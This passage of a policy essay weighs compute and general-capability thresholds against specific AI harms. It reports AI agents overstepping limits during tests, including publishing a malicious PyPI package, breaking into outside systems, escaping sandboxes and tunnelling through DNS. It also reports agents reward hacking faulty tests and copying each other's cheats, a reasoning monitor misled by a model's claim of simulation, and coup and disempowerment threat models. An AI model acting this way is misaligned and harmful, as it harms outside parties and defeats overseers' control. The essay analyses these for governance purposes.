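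A general index might have prompted a search even earlier, since Anthropic's internal index had risen unusually fast with Mythos Preview in April. But the company couldn't have learned from the index that it needed to hire cryptographers. Once the companies knew what the danger was, they responded by restricting access to the findings and moving up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's protections to cover new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

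A rule that stopped such models at a set score for general intelligence might also have prevented defenders from making the discovery. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in a passage Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that AI attacks could hardly have come at a better time, because the world is now choosing new cryptographic standards. The attacks could weed out the weak candidates and give people more confidence in the rest. This benefit depends on honest researchers finding the flaws first.

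### Models trained on DNA

Biological models present the opposite problem, because companies have named the danger but their frameworks don't cover the models. In February 2025, the non-profit Arc Institute and its collaborators released Evo 2, a model with 40 billion parameters that they trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA instead of English text. The 6ND rule gives roughly 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, about a fifth of the European threshold and a forty-fifth of the American one.

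President Biden's order set a lower threshold for biological models and would easily have covered the model, but President Trump had revoked the order a month earlier. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model that generates only DNA sequences probably wouldn't count as general-purpose, so it could pass 10^25 FLOP and still fall outside the rules.

King and colleagues used Evo, a family of genome language models, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2025). They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and the researchers started from a small, very well-studied virus. The result is little evidence of what a novice could do, since experts chose the designs and did the laboratory work.

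Evo 2's developers tried to limit misuse by leaving the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues tested how well this protection holds up when others train the model further. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting the sequences of viruses it hadn't seen. On one test of a more worrying skill, it scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fine-tuning therefore partly reversed the safeguard, but the ability it restored was weak.

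A general-capability trigger would work worst here, because a model that handles only DNA probably wouldn't get a general score at all. OpenAI's biological threshold describes the right kind of harm but binds only OpenAI. A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, as in the 2023 order, would work better, though it would also cover a lot of harmless medical research. Companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers are buying, whatever model designed it.

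### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies found that their models had attacked real computer systems during tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed three cases in July. In September, Anthropic added a fourth, from January, which it had discovered in August while gathering records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million records then found no other cases as serious.

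All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside supplier. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

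Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures and thought the models had believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation. Its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from various points with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model behaved much the same until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", which favoured whatever let them continue, and "recklessness" in pursuing the task.

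A hacking threshold could have identified these models as able to break into real systems, but it couldn't have predicted which of them would do so when they weren't supposed to. Anthropic's comparison of models shows the difference:

- **An internal research model**, about as capable as Mythos 5, also broke into outside systems but stopped once it realised they were real. This may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.
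- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the exercise included it. Adding clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to go ahead.
- **Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5**, which are newer, took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs of a simulated version of the test. Mythos 5 did so in about 80%.

A general score would not have shown most of this. It would have rated Mythos 5 and the research model about equally, and would probably have rated Mythos 5.1 at least as high as Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5.1 behaved better. The 30% figure is uncertain because the newer models acted only after writing, correctly, that the test environment was simulated.

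OpenAI's framework comes closer to naming this harm than Anthropic's. Its entry for High cyber capability says that a model able to work for a long time on its own might bypass the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and so undermine the company's control of every other risk. OpenAI also has a Research Category for undermining safeguards, which covers "ability and propensity", but a High rating depends on ability. Anthropic's nearest threshold concerns misaligned models that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. It doesn't obviously cover a model that attacks outside parties during a test.

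A regulator could set a threshold on propensity, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that takes a severely harmful action in more than 5% of runs on a set of such tests. The measured rate would depend heavily on which situations the testers had thought of. Anthropic had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, so its pre-release tests gave no warning.

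Containment doesn't require such a forecast. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. A general trigger could have required someone to check the isolation before testing any very capable model, which would probably have helped, though not in every case. In the UK AI Security Institute's July test, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

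Anthropic's new system for blocking dangerous actions as they happen caught these behaviours reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

### OpenAI's second pause

OpenAI's case involved far more agents. Thousands got out of their sandbox in July, and hundreds took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face. The company paused training for two weeks and tightened its controls.

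On September 20, another agent reached the internet during an information-search task, not a hacking exercise, although it wasn't supposed to have access. It could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. Hiding messages in DNS requests is an old technique that probably takes much less skill than the Critical cyber threshold describes, and asking a chatbot for help falls far short of severe harm.

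OpenAI paused training again anyway. Its framework requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical level and the company hasn't specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI attributed this pause to a gap in its network restrictions, which it wanted to fix and test before continuing. In August OpenAI had likewise described the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as separate developments.

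Something like a general-capability trigger influenced which models OpenAI stopped using. Kahn quotes an OpenAI official saying that the company had halted all use of its "most capable models". The failure was in containment, but the company used overall capability to decide where another failure would be most dangerous. That is a reasonable use of a rough measure, particularly when there is no time to test each model for each danger.

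OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company now bars internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. These controls would be useful if another agent escaped, whether or not it was good at hacking or biology.

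Anthropic has since held back a model too. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Anthropic's policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the delay looks like another precaution that no threshold required.

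### Harm to individual users

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern much more ordinary harms. Eight US state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

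OpenAI deliberately excludes such cases from its thresholds, and each conversation falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophe. But rare failures can do a lot of damage when a product has enough users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people. If it gave harmful replies to even one in a thousand of them, about 1,200 people a week would have received one, though the estimate isn't evidence that ChatGPT harmed any of them.

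Training compute is nearly irrelevant to whether a model harms a person in distress. An outside estimate puts GPT-4o above the European compute threshold and below the American one, but a model on the other side of either threshold would be no safer for that person. A general capability score isn't much more useful. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, which might make them more likely to encourage a delusion, but companies can make a model more or less sycophantic without changing its overall ability.

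The number of users would be a more sensible trigger. A regulator could require a company with, say, ten million users to test how its chatbot responds to people in crisis and to report serious failures. The attorneys general didn't need a frontier-AI threshold to sue, but a lawsuit usually begins after somebody has been hurt.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run many copies of a model together, and how a model behaves alone may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the test, which its instructions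 forbade.

In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. In others, Vaid connected 256 agents in a network and let each one see the code of six neighbours over five rounds. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Most of the results below come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
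|---|---|
| Nothing, because they worked alone | 7% |
| A record of honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the record showed as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Network neighbours, none of whom cheated | 2% |
| Network neighbours, at least one of whom cheated | 44% |

Behaviour changed enormously even though the weights and the rule against cheating stayed the same. This may be partly because a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to cheat. But the "accepted" label also mattered. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

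The models behaved differently, but the differences did not follow their general ability. After one accepted cheat, the older GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Claude models are not immune, however. In another study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

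The experiments have important limits, since Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one bad test. In the networks, cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But when agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't.

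No threshold names this behaviour, and passing a bad programming test does no serious harm in itself, but agents could copy something worse in the same way. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, though that doesn't show they learned it from one another. A general score can't be used to detect the problem because it would be the same for a model working alone and for 256 copies working together.

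Testers could learn more by putting agents in groups where they can see one another's graded work, as Vaid recommends. Some remedies apply to the group rather than the model. When honest agents in the networks warned their neighbours about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

### Slow harms to society

Other critics worry about changes too gradual to produce a distinct incident. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies now need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives them a strong reason to look after people's interests. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken. Nobody would have to intend this, because a company that kept its human staff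 could lose business to one that didn't, and a country that limited its use of AI could fall behind its rivals. Companies that grew rich from AI could then pay for lobbying and media that made the change harder to reverse.

One objection is that voters could tax the profits and share them. Norway earns a great deal from oil, which relatively few workers produce, and it is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs police officers and officials who can refuse an order. The disagreement is largely about whether institutions that developed when people were necessary would survive a long period when they weren't, and there is no good historical test of that.

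A general index is somewhat relevant here because it might indicate when AI could do most jobs. But the harm would depend much more on how far society came to rely on AI, which governments could measure directly, for example by labour's share of national income or the proportion of official decisions that AI systems make. Anthropic's policy is a small precedent, because it calls its triggers "capability or usage" thresholds and applies the one on misaligned models only to systems that people rely on heavily. Anthropic expects that these might eventually include systems inside governments. However, the threshold covers sabotage by the systems and does not cover a loss of influence by the people who used to do the work.

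AI could speed up the concentration of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that anyone seizing power has always needed many other people to cooperate, some of whom might refuse. A leader with enough capable AI systems might need very few people. The systems could also be secretly loyal to whoever trained them. A capability threshold can identify a model that could run a coup, but the danger depends on who controls the model.

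One existing policy, Anthropic's, partly deals with this. It recommends that every frontier company restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with models that reach Anthropic's AI research threshold. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the recommendation if other companies don't.

Mass persuasion is easier to study. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people about 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than the model's size, so neither training compute nor a general intelligence score would reliably predict how persuasive a model is. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

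After dropping persuasion from its main framework, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its newer governance framework, but it calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers to monitor how people use its models after release. This makes sense because a political message that is harmless when one voter sends it to another may be harmful when ten thousand fake accounts post it, and testing the model before release can't distinguish the two uses. But OpenAI can monitor only the models it runs itself, so it won't see what people do with a model they have downloaded.

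### Other laws and a catch-all trigger

Defenders of narrow thresholds can reply that other laws suit many of these harms better. Election law can require campaigns to disclose who paid for a message. Competition authorities can block a merger, and consumer law can make a company pay for misleading parents. These laws regulate conduct, money or market power, the source of much of the harm, and they apply regardless of the model's size.

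With a catch-all trigger, by contrast, officials can't tell which response is needed. Suppose an index reached 170 and this triggered a legal emergency. Officials who feared disempowerment might tax AI profits, while those who feared a coup might forbid the army to use systems that obey one person.

The top loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's governance framework describes a model that is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", can work alone for long periods and can evade monitoring. The first criterion is about as close to a general-intelligence threshold as anything a large AI company has published. But the framework's safeguards section covers all dangers together and doesn't specify what OpenAI must do when a model reaches that tier. OpenAI also warns that most of its loss-of-control tiers may change substantially.

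The reply about other laws works well for harm to users and fairly well for persuasion. It is weaker for gradual disempowerment, because the theory predicts that legislatures would become less responsive to ordinary people. By the time there is clear evidence of the problem, they might fail to use the powers they have.

A general score could help with that problem if reaching it created a duty for the government instead of the developer. A law could require the legislature to review its rules on tax, elections and military command when AI systems reached a certain score, or after five years if they hadn't. The legislature could decide during the review which of the dangers had become real. A review prompted by a misleading score would do little harm.
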